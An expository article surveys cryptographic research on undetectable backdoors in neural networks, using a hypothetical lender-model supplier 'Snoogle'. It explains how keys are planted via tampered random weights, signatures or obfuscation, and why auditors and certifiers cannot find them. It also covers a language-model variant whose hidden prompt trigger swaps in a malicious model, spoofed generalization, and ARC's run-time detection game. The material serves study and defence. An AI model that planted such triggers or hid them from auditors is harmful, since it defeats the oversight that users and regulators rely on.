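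Suppose an auditor had an efficient program that could recognise Snoogle's models. Someone with a set of vectors, unsure whether they are plain Gaussian or pancakes, could use them as the gᵢ, run the ordinary training program and give the resulting model to the auditor's program. The output would show which kind of vectors they were. Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient method for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, and no such algorithm is known. In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed directly, with no quantum step, that CLWE is hard if ordinary LWE is hard.

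The weights still contain all the evidence, and an auditor with unlimited computing time could find it by trying one direction after another until the layers appeared. The backdoor is undetectable in the computational sense, because finding the evidence takes too long. The usual statistical tools don't shorten the search. Spectral methods, for instance, look for directions in which the numbers spread out more or less than expected, but the pancakes have almost exactly the expected spread in every direction, including s.

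A cryptographic proof to the bank that Snoogle ran the agreed training program on the agreed data wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, unless the proof also covered how Snoogle drew its random numbers.

### A second version with ReLU neurons

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over its neurons and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the gᵢ with a slightly larger spread along a secret direction that involves only a few input features. Adding a multiple of that direction to the input raises the average, which can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

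Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data spreads most, and sparse PCA looks for such a direction with few non-zero entries. For suitable settings, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can tell whether the data contains a weak direction of this kind. They derive this from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a large random graph of n nodes where each pair is linked with probability 1/2. If someone adds links so that a group of far fewer than √n nodes are all linked to each other, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for cosines because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

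The advantage of having the key is also less clear. For an input of length 1, a variance along the secret direction of twice the normal value, and an offset of length 2, the formulas in the 2022 paper give an average activation of about 0.40 before the offset and 1.20 after it. But someone without the key can reach about 0.89 by adding an offset of the same length in an arbitrary direction at right angles to the input, because longer inputs produce larger activations in any network of this type.

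### What this does to robustness certificates

Besides accuracy, a bank might want a certificate that no small change to an application can alter the decision. A certifier is an efficient program that reads the complete model and either issues such a certificate or declines.

Suppose a training method produces models with no misclassified neighbours within some distance of any input, and somebody can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor for this method with a key shorter than that distance. In the backdoored models, every input has a neighbour within that distance that gets the opposite label. A robustness certifier can't distinguish these models from the honest ones, so it must certify both about equally often. If it certifies the honest models, it also certifies models that are not robust anywhere. To avoid ever certifying the backdoored models, it must reject nearly all the honest ones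 too.

The argument covers every efficient certifier, including future ones. It doesn't extend to signature checks, because a certifier that reads the code could refuse any model that contains one. The random-feature backdoor also works with any method for choosing the wᵢ, including methods designed to make linear models certifiably robust. A bank could still try defences that don't require detecting the backdoor, such as averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input.

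### What the key is worth

The construction applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights never change, which limits its practical use because engineers normally train all the layers. Further training would change the gᵢ, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor can survive that.

Snoogle would also lose business, because every trigger uses the same offset. After one purchase, a customer could subtract the original application from the "cleaned" one to get the key, and anyone they shared it with could use the backdoor without paying Snoogle. If the key leaked to the bank, the bank could use it to expose Snoogle. It would compute ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every neuron and find a thousand values close to half-integers, which would not happen by chance.

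In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious problem that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed. People without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in these models than the key provides. The 2022 paper proved that the key is hidden but did not compare the key holder's attacks with those an outsider could find.

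A method that finds close misclassified neighbours in backdoored models must also find them in honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So the honest models were not robust at that distance either, and a certifier is right to reject them. The general argument about certificates still holds, but it needs a training method that produces models robust at the distance of the key, and random Fourier features seem to be a poor example of one.

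### The backdoor in ordinary Python

In September 2026 a team mostly from Old Dominion University built the cosine backdoor with numpy and scipy, two standard Python numerical libraries. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a model with 64 inputs, 1,200 cosines and a key that involves 10 of the inputs. After training on 6,000 examples, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%.

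At first, the key flipped only 86.9% of the labels. The team traced this to its parameters, which allowed the half-integers to be off by a tolerance τ of up to 0.1. With m = 1,200 cosines, that makes the error bound τ√m about 3.5, which is far too large. After the team reduced τ to 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% to 99.9% of the labels.

None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one at the usual 5% significance level. Three examined the gᵢ, for instance for deviations from the bell curve, and three compared the models' behaviour. The team repeated one test of each type in ten configurations, with keys that involved up to half of the inputs, and again found no significant difference. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests are general-purpose and none checks for thin parallel layers. One is a spectral test, which the pancakes should pass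 because their spread is almost normal. The team also warns that CLWE may not be hard at such small sizes. The experiment does show that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software.

A random fake key flipped 48.9% of the labels, which the team treats only as the chance level that shows the real key is special. But if the fake keys were about as large as the real one, an outsider could flip a typical label after trying about two random offsets, which fits what Christ and Gunn noticed. The real key would then be more convenient, because it works the first time on nearly every input, but it wouldn't let its holder do anything an outsider couldn't.

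### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published their own construction in July 2026. It works in networks of any depth, and they prove that its key gives a power that efficient outsiders lack. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a table A of Gaussian numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this table alone.
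- The remaining layers are free to learn anything, provided that together they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Two points that enter these layers some way apart must also come out some way apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers have long used random tables like the one in the first condition to compress data, because such tables roughly preserve the distances between data points, as William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. Most digital data meets the third condition. The second is the hardest to meet. It rules out ordinary ReLU neurons, which send all negative numbers to 0, but allows "leaky" ReLUs, which only shrink negative numbers. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, since such a layer would merge some points. A network that ends in ten class scores therefore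 doesn't usually qualify, but one that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for another program to classify does qualify.

The key z is a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. Snoogle draws every row of A from the Gaussian distribution, but restricted to rows whose product with z is almost zero. Adding the key to an input then changes almost nothing after the first layer:

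A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before and can't amplify a tiny difference, so the output barely changes even though every entry of the input is different. This is the opposite of flipping a label, so Snoogle could not use it to sell loan approvals. But it could alter every entry of an approved application and know in advance that the score would stay almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems as possible harms, and they leave open whether a similar method could give more control.

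### Hardly any evidence in the weights

An honest trainer's random table almost certainly contains keys of this sort too, but the trainer doesn't know what they are. For a given z and small κ, the product of a Gaussian row with z is at most κ√n in absolute value with probability about 0.8κ, so all m rows meet this bound with probability about (0.8κ)ᵐ. Since there are 2ⁿ possible lists z, the expected number of keys is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ, which is above 1 as long as κ is somewhat larger than 2^(−n/m).

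Snoogle's procedure can produce the same tables as honest sampling, but with slightly different frequencies. A table with twice the average number of keys comes up twice as often as it would under honest sampling. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys varies very little between tables, so the frequencies are close to those of honest sampling.

The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored training procedures is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose an auditor receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, and has to guess which it is. If the distance is ε, the guess is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2, however much computing power the auditor has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that ε is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They call the backdoor statistically undetectable, meaning that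 the weights contain hardly any evidence of it. With random Fourier features, the weights do contain conclusive evidence, but nobody can find it in a feasible amount of time.

An auditor can still do slightly better than chance. With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 rows, √(m/n) is 0.1, so if we ignore constants and the logarithm, the best possible auditor guesses right about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit: the auditor adds up the squares of all the entries of A. An honest table has an expected total of mn = 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Snoogle's rows have almost no component along z, which lowers each row's expected sum of squares by about 1 and the expected total to 999,900. With a difference this small relative to the standard deviation, the auditor guesses right about 51.4% of the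 time.

That is useless for judging one model, but an auditor with 2,000 models from Snoogle, all made this way, could combine the totals. The combined shortfall would be 200,000 against a standard deviation of about 63,000, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If the distance were negligible in the cryptographic sense, no realistic number of models would be enough. Making the distance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many inputs per row.

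### How strong the key is

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength to compare the key holder with outsiders. It is the smallest output distance that any efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the distance that the key holder can guarantee. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can guarantee a smaller distance than any efficient outsider can achieve. By this kind of comparison, the random Fourier backdoor scores below 1.

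For the new construction they prove a strength of roughly

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D),

where D measures how unevenly the later layers treat distances: the most they stretch any distance divided by the least. The proof explains the second condition. If an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the later layers could not have brought them together, so the first layer must have. The difference between the two inputs would then be a short list of whole numbers that A sends almost to zero, and finding one is as hard as standard lattice problems. The outsider fails to find even one such pair, while the key holder gets a partner for every input.

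In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves 10²⁷. The later layers can greatly reduce this. Ten layers of leaky ReLUs with the common slope of 0.01 for negative inputs can contribute a factor of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ to D, which leaves a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷. If each of the nine later weight tables also stretches some directions six times as much as others, they can contribute another factor of about 10⁷, which leaves no guarantee. These are worst cases, and a real network may reduce the strength much less.

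Numerical precision is another limit. The theorem assumes that weights can have as many digits as the proof requires. Ordinary 32-bit weights have about seven, so with 10,000 inputs, rounding alone would leave the entries of Az at around 10⁻⁶ rather than the 10⁻²⁸ required in the example.

### Ankle boots

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's frozen first layer compresses each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier applied to the network's embeddings reaches about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. So a network that meets the three conditions can still learn something useful.

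In their illustration, a scaled-up key covers a picture of an ankle boot with a visible pattern. The network places this altered picture much closer to the original than it places a picture of another ankle boot chosen at random. To leave room for the pattern, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

The theorem guarantees little at this size. With n/m at about 3, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, the guaranteed strength is far below 1, and √(m/n) is 0.57, which is not small. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the actual distance, but if the planted products are close to zero, an auditor should be able to guess right about 58% of the time by adding up squares. The experiment shows that the key works, but it does not establish how well the key is hidden.

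They tested the strength separately on single tables with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 rows. The key reduced the length of Az to between 1.6 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the key, the best of three search methods reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.13, which is hundreds of millions of times larger. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, can recover a key if Snoogle makes the products extremely small. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the products stayed above a certain size.

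With 30 rows, a value around 10⁻¹⁰ is far smaller than anything an honestly generated table of that size would contain. The statistical guarantee therefore no longer applies, and an auditor with unlimited time could find the key and know that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient auditors would still fail, but they have no proof. If they are right, Snoogle can get a much stronger key by accepting computational rather than statistical undetectability.

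### Proving who trained a model

A developer can also use the same key honestly, to prove later that they trained a model this way. Once they publish z, anyone with black-box access to the model can check that its outputs on z and the all-zero input are almost equal. Nobody else could have found such a z efficiently, even with all the weights. The model loses almost no quality, because training it this way barely changes the distribution of models.

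Publishing z works as proof only once, since anyone can repeat it afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the developer knows a suitable z without revealing it. This shows who trained a model, provided nobody has altered it. A thief who adds a little noise to the first layer makes Az much larger and can cause the check to fail, probably with no visible loss of accuracy.

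### Classifiers that someone has already trained

In all these constructions, honest random weights follow a known distribution, the Gaussian. A pre-trained image classifier has no such baseline for comparison, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Two papers from May 2026 address this problem in different ways.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) define undetectability against their own baseline, the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. They prove that telling their backdoored model from this noisy copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA, provided that the original classifier makes its decisions with a large enough margin to withstand the noise. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, accuracy fell by 1.5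 to 8.5 percentage points, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would never produce the noisy copy, so a backdoored model that is indistinguishable from it may still be distinguishable from a normal model. They conjecture but do not prove that their own backdoor is undetectable in two common types of image classifier. In their tests, the backdoor had high success rates with almost no loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tried removed it without ruining the model.

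## Obfuscating a whole neural network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of having no baseline for pre-trained classifiers by changing what honest suppliers deliver. In its scenario, every supplier trains a network however it likes, then applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) before releasing it. The auditor then only has to compare obfuscated models with each other, which is the comparison that the definition of iO covers.

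They prove that Snoogle can plant a backdoor in such a model that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether any natural training procedure allows both. Each of their own constructions has only one of these properties: the signature check is non-replicable, and the random-feature backdoor is white-box undetectable.

### From a network to a circuit and back

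iO works on Boolean circuits, so the supplier has to convert the network twice. The network takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the result is above 1/2. An honest supplier goes through four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Keep the first k binary digits of each input, and compile the network's arithmetic into AND, OR and NOT gates.
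3. Obfuscate the resulting circuit with iO.
4. Turn the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU neurons.

Step 2 loses a little precision. Dropping the later digits changes the network's output by at most L/2ᵏ, where L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the inputs.

The gates in step 4 are easy to build. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, and 1 − a computes NOT. Reading the binary digits of an input is harder. The first digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. For an input on the ramp, the computed digit is a fraction such as 0.4, and the gates that receive it produce meaningless outputs.

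Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a method that John Fearnley and colleagues developed for a different problem. The network contains 2n + 1 copies of the circuit, runs them on slightly shifted versions of the input, and returns the median of their answers. The shifts are spaced so that each of the n inputs can land on a ramp in at most one copy. At least n + 1 copies therefore receive proper digits, and the median lies within the range of those copies' answers.

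The error bounds for the two conversions add up to 7L/2ᵏ. Even if L is a million, k = 33 keeps the error below 0.001, and the label can change only if the original output was within 0.001 of 1/2. So approximation is a weak objection to the construction, at least in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, the shifts have to be much smaller than the last digit that counts. For an image of 784 pixels and k = 33, this takes about 46 binary digits per input, which is more than the 24 in a 32-bit floating-point number but fits within the 53 in a 64-bit one.

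### A lock that may have no key

Snoogle follows the same steps, but it adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it. It treats the leading digits of the inputs as the application w. The trailing digits, which are too small to matter, carry a candidate seed u and a candidate signature σ. The new circuit computes

C̃(x) = c if G(u) = y and σ is a valid signature on w, and C(x) otherwise.

C is the honest circuit and c is the answer Snoogle wants. G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and y is G(s) for a random seed s that Snoogle keeps secret. The backdoor key consists of s and the signing key. In a 784-pixel image, one trailing digit per pixel is enough to hold the seed and a 512-bit signature.

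The proof that nobody notices the check takes two steps:

1. Replace C by a circuit that contains the whole check, but with 256 random bits as y. As with the dummy version of the secret-string program, the probability that a random y has a seed is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If y has no seed, no input can pass the check, and the new circuit computes the same function as C. By the definition of iO, nobody can tell the two apart after obfuscation.
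2. Replace the random y by G(s). Anyone who noticed this could also tell the output of G from random bits. They would take the string in question, build the circuit around it, obfuscate the circuit and see how their test responds.

The final conversion to a network doesn't affect the argument. The procedure is public, so anyone who could tell the two networks apart could tell the obfuscated circuits apart by converting them first.

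Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an arbitrary hard puzzle could not replace the generator. Snoogle could put a large logical formula into the circuit and let anyone with a satisfying assignment open the backdoor. Finding such assignments is hard in general, but this only means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every formula. A detector with the solution to Snoogle's formula built in would still detect the backdoor. Undetectability requires every efficient detector to fail on a randomly drawn model, so the puzzle has to be hard on average, as it is with a pseudorandom generator.

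This proof does not use the signature. The signature check prevents a customer who learns s by buying one trigger from making triggers for everyone else.

The published proof that the triggers work has a small gap. It applies the error bound for slowly changing functions to the backdoored circuit, although that circuit's output jumps at every trigger. The gap is easy to close because Snoogle's triggers have exactly k digits per input. The shifts are too small to change any of those digits, so at most one copy fails to detect the trigger, and the median is c.

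In a version for language models, a trigger makes the model switch to a second, malicious language model. Text has no trailing digits in which to hide bits, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can hide them in a prompt some other way, and give deliberate typos as an example. With one bit per word, a random 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled, so a real attacker would need a subtler method. This version has no signature check, and anyone who learns the seed from one triggering prompt can reuse it.

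### Inputs between 0 and 1

Gerault and colleagues showed, with an attack on AES, that cryptography can lose its security when it is implemented in a neural network that computes with real numbers. The question is fairly new. The Schneier on Security post *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* discussed a first version of their paper in February 2025, and the final version appeared in 2026.

AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k through XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The natural way to build this from neurons is ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x), which equals the distance between x and k. This is correct for bits, but it leaks the key if an attacker can enter other numbers. Suppose the attacker sets x to 0.01 and then to −0.01. If k is 0, the distance is 0.01 both times, but if k is 1, it changes from 0.99 to 1.01. The difference carries through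 to the final output, so the attacker can work out the key bit without seeing any weights.

In the code that Gerault and colleagues published, an attacker can recover all 128 key bits with 512 pairs of inputs. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 raises this to 4,096 pairs but doesn't stop the attack. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 would stop it, but they point out that no continuous network can do that. The 2n + 1 copies are meant to overcome the same obstacle. The remedy from Gerault and colleagues sets the output to zero for inputs too far from both 0 and 1. It slowed encryption by 0.3% to 2.8% in their benchmark.

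Fractional inputs don't help an auditor detect the backdoor in an obfuscated classifier. They help the AES attacker because that attacker has only black-box access and the secret key is in the weights. The auditor already has all the weights, which anyone can compute from the obfuscated circuit. iO's guarantee covers every efficient computation on that circuit, including one that converts it to a network and tries 0.4 or −7 as an input. If such inputs produce strange outputs, they do so practically as often in honest models as in backdoored ones.

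Non-replicability is less certain, because it depends on the signature scheme. A customer who has bought one trigger knows s, and might look for a "signature" made of fractions that the network accepts. In exact arithmetic the median rules this out, because most copies receive proper bits, so a changed answer means at least one copy has received a genuine forgery. But computers round numbers, which Kalavasis and colleagues don't analyse, and Kim and Lee broke the AES remedy by exploiting rounding. Nobody seems to have tried similar attacks on the median construction.

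### Why iO seemed too weak in 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that iO's guarantees are too weak for white-box undetectability. Two years later, Kalavasis and colleagues used iO to prove white-box undetectability. Both are right because they compare the backdoored model with different honest models.

Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind natural training procedures, which output ordinary networks. A network made from an obfuscated circuit looks nothing like these, so an auditor could pick it out immediately without understanding it. Kalavasis and colleagues make obfuscation part of the honest procedure, so an auditor can still see that a model is obfuscated but no longer has reason to find that suspicious.

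### Why an honest supplier might obfuscate

The theorem matters in practice only if honest suppliers have reasons to obfuscate. Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons, protecting trade secrets and keeping training data private. A competitor who has the weights can study how the model works or reuse parts of it for other products, and attackers can sometimes recover parts of the training data from the weights.

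Companies often protect their best models by keeping them on their own servers and answering queries. With good obfuscation, they could send the model to customers, who would run it on their own hardware and save the supplier the computing costs. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to how Microsoft distributes Office as machine code and keeps the source code private.

Successful obfuscation has been described as reducing white-box access to roughly black-box access, which is more than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) promises. iO does hide anything that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Suppose a network stores customer records in weights it never uses. Setting those weights to zero gives a network of the same size that computes the same function, so nobody can efficiently extract the records from the obfuscated version.

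Obfuscation preserves any influence that training records have on a model's outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent membership inference attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. They refer suppliers to other defences such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model.

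### If the auditor can refuse

An auditor who is allowed to reject obfuscated models doesn't need to worry about this theorem. Snoogle would have to deliver an ordinary network and rely instead on a signature check or on tampering with the random numbers.

If the rules require the auditor to accept obfuscated models, searching the file for backdoors is pointless, because Snoogle's model will pass any efficient test practically as often as an honest model that behaves the same on ordinary inputs. Ordinary tests of accuracy and fairness still work. A customer can also change the last digits of each input before running the model. Kalavasis and colleagues mention this defence but expect that an attacker could adapt to it.

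As a compromise between these two rules, the supplier could show the auditor the plain network in confidence, together with the random numbers the obfuscator used. The auditor would then repeat the conversion and obfuscation and check that the result is identical to the file customers receive. This would expose any check Snoogle had added to the circuit, while customers would still see only the obfuscated version. But the supplier would have to trust the auditor with its secrets, and the process would not reveal a backdoor already in the trained weights.

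### Cost and unnatural honest models

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits. They consider such models more contrived than the networks in their own construction.

This objection is hard to answer at present. No supplier can deliver such a model, because iO is far too slow, as Bogdanov and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both point out. Converting back to a network makes the problem worse, since for a 784-pixel image the final network contains 1,569 copies of a circuit that is already too large to run. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

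The honest models are also unnatural in a smaller way. The definition of iO only covers circuits of equal size, so an honest supplier has to pad its circuit with idle gates until it is as large as one with Snoogle's check. For a language model, the padding has to be as large as a second language model. Honest suppliers would have no reason to add it unless an industry standard required them to round sizes up.

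Kalavasis and colleagues suggest two ways to make the attack more practical. One is to use the software industry's informal obfuscation methods. These are fast, but the proof would no longer apply, and a skilled analyst might find the check. The other is to look for a cryptographic tool weaker than iO that still gives white-box undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues have since done this for their restricted class of networks, but their backdoor preserves outputs, so it can't turn a rejection into an approval.

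The objection would be much weaker if obfuscation ever took little computation. Suppliers would then have good commercial reasons to use it, and obfuscated models would be normal. A regulator who had already allowed obfuscation would have given up the ability to inspect those models for backdoors.

### A model that is right only on its training data

*Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) uses iO for a much cruder deception. Snoogle's backdoored classifier is accurate on practically every application, whereas the paper's "spoofed" classifier gets every training example right but does no better than chance on other inputs. An examiner with the complete program still can't tell the spoofed classifier from a perfect one.

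One of their examples is a drug company that compares drugs A and B in a large trial. It publishes the data with a model that recommends one of the two drugs for each patient. The model fits the trial data perfectly, so doctors start to use it. The company has deliberately made it fail for some future patients, and plans to sell them a new drug C. Repeating the trial would be too expensive, so nobody checks the model.

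In the formal definition, a learning program receives a set of labelled examples and produces a classifier that is right on all of them. The classifier is equally likely to be right on every valid input or on only half of them. The program "strongly spoofs" the true function if no efficient examiner, given the classifier and the examples, can tell which case holds with more than 2/3 accuracy. Being right half the time is the worst possible result for a yes-or-no label, because people could reverse the answers of a classifier that was wrong more often.

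The examiner has the classifier's full code and all the training examples with their labels. The examiner also knows what makes an input valid and can check any proposed input, but has no valid input from outside the training set and no way to make one. The labels aren't secret, because in this construction the correct label of every valid input is 1.

### Inputs that nobody can make up

Moitra and colleagues attach signatures to inputs to make new ones hard to produce. A valid input consists of a random string, many short hashes of it (computed by public hash functions), and a signature on each hash. The signature scheme must give each message exactly one valid signature.

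The proof uses the signature σ of a hash value that doesn't occur in the training set. Moitra and colleagues change the classifier so that it returns an error on every input that contains σ, and show that nobody can notice this change once the classifier is obfuscated.

An examiner who could notice the change could also forge the signature σ. They would write a third program that returns an error on inputs containing σ only if the first bit of σ is 1. They don't need to know σ to write it, because every input the rule affects contains σ, so the program can verify σ and read its first bit. The third program computes the same function as the changed classifier if that bit is 1, and the same function as the unchanged one if it is 0. By the definition of iO, the obfuscated third program looks like whichever one it matches, so the examiner's test reveals the first bit. Repeating this for the other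 bits gives the whole signature.

The proof makes such changes one at a time to both the perfect classifier and the spoofed one, until each answers 1 on the training examples and returns an error on everything else. The two resulting programs compute the same function, so nobody can tell them apart after obfuscation, and therefore nobody could tell the original two apart either.

The number of changes is manageable because the hashes are short. With 1,000 training examples, the proof uses 12-bit hashes, which have 4,096 possible values. If the random strings have 128 bits, there are 128 hash functions, so at most 524,288 changes are needed. The changes could miss a valid input outside the training set only if all 128 of its hashes also occurred among the training examples. Each hash does so with probability below 1/4. Even with 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, the chance that the changes miss any of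 them is at most 2¹²⁸ × 4⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁸.

### Fresh examples expose the spoof

An examiner with one new valid input has a 50% chance of catching the spoofed classifier, and with ten the chance rises to 99.9%. Moitra and colleagues say that detection is trivial when fresh data is plentiful. A bank would notice the spoof at once if it tested the classifier on applications with known outcomes that the supplier had never seen, but the same test would not find Snoogle's backdoor.

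Spoofing is therefore a danger only where new examples are very hard to get. Even the drug trial doesn't match the theorem exactly. Real patients carry no signatures, and an examiner could easily invent a realistic patient record but wouldn't know the outcome of treating that patient. In the theorem, the outcome is known but the record is missing.

The objections about computational overhead and contrived models apply here too. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the spoofed classifier is an obfuscated program that doesn't look like the output of natural training. The perfect classifier in the comparison is also obfuscated, so an examiner could reject both.

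Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs neither iO nor any other unproven assumption. For any fixed exponent c, a builder can make a spoofed model that fools every examiner whose running time is at most on the order of nᶜ, where n is the input length. The builder needs more time than the examiner, but only polynomial time. The model is essentially a long table of labels. In the accurate version, an algorithm too slow for the examiner to repeat generates the whole table, and the labels look random. The spoofed version keeps the entries that the training examples use and fills the rest with random labels. However, each examiner is only guaranteed to fail at infinitely many input lengths, not at all of them.

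The stronger theorem also applies to attempts to predict from a network's weights how well it will do on new inputs. Some proposed formulas, for example, multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If iO and unique signatures exist, no efficiently computable formula will predict this correctly for every model. Such a formula could still work well for networks from ordinary training, which don't contain obfuscated programs.

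## Detecting a backdoor trigger when the model runs

So far, the auditor has had to decide from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. This is static detection, and Snoogle can defeat it by tampering with the random numbers used for training or by obfuscating the whole network. A bank can instead use run-time detection, which means checking whether each application is a trigger as it arrives. The bank then doesn't have to search for triggers, because a customer who wants to use the backdoor has to submit one.

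In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for theoretical approaches to aligning AI systems.

### The rules of the game

The two sides agree on a class of functions, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Each function labels n-bit inputs with 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

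1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label than f does, but on a random input from D it may differ from f with probability at most ε.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a fresh random input x, or f* and the trigger x*, and has to decide which pair it is.

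The defender gets the function's full description and can draw random inputs from D and label them with the function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the games. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some defender's method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In Snoogle's case, f would be an honest loan classifier. A randomly chosen applicant pays for an approval, and Snoogle changes the model so that it decides differently for this applicant but for hardly anyone else. The application looks like any other because it comes from the same distribution, so the bank has to find something odd about the model and the application together. The signed applications from Snoogle's earlier scheme don't quite fit the game, because Snoogle creates them by altering real ones and a random application almost never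 carries a valid signature.

### Why the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger

The order of the first three steps matters a great deal. An example is the class of "password" functions on 20-bit inputs, each of which accepts one string and rejects the roughly one million others.

If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could make f accept only x* and make f* accept only some other random string. Then f would already have a backdoor at x*, and f* would remove it. The two functions would differ on only two inputs, one of which is x*. Whether the defender is given f or f*, they would receive a function that accepts one random string, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases look the same, so even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess.

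Under the real rules, the attacker first commits to an f that accepts some string a. Then x* is drawn, and it almost certainly differs from a. The only password function that disagrees with f on x* is the one that accepts x*. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the function accepts x*, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

### Retraining and voting

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures flexibility as the size of the largest set the class shatters. Password functions have VC dimension 1, since they can give either label to one input but can't accept two. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every possible way,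 but no set of four. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the paper.

Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above 1/2.

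The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of d inputs. D gives probability ε to each of d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to the last one. The attacker labels the d − 1 inputs at random to get f, then flips the label of x* to get f*. Every labelling of the set belongs to the class, so f* looks as normal as f. The defender can only guess, except when the input is the last one.

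The defence that gives the lower limit tries to estimate f's output on the given input and compares it with the output of the model being tested. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the possibly backdoored model, and trains a new model on them. Even if the labels come from f*, nearly all of them match f, so the new model learns f and differs from f* on the trigger. This can fail if the sample includes an input on which f and f* differ. Small samples make that unlikely, but they also make the new model less accurate, so the defender trains many new models on separate small samples and takes a majority vote.

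For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, the constants in the proof require samples of 200,000 examples. The chance that a sample contains a disagreement is therefore at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 20%. On a sample with no disagreements, a prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth mislabels a new random input with probability at most 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%.

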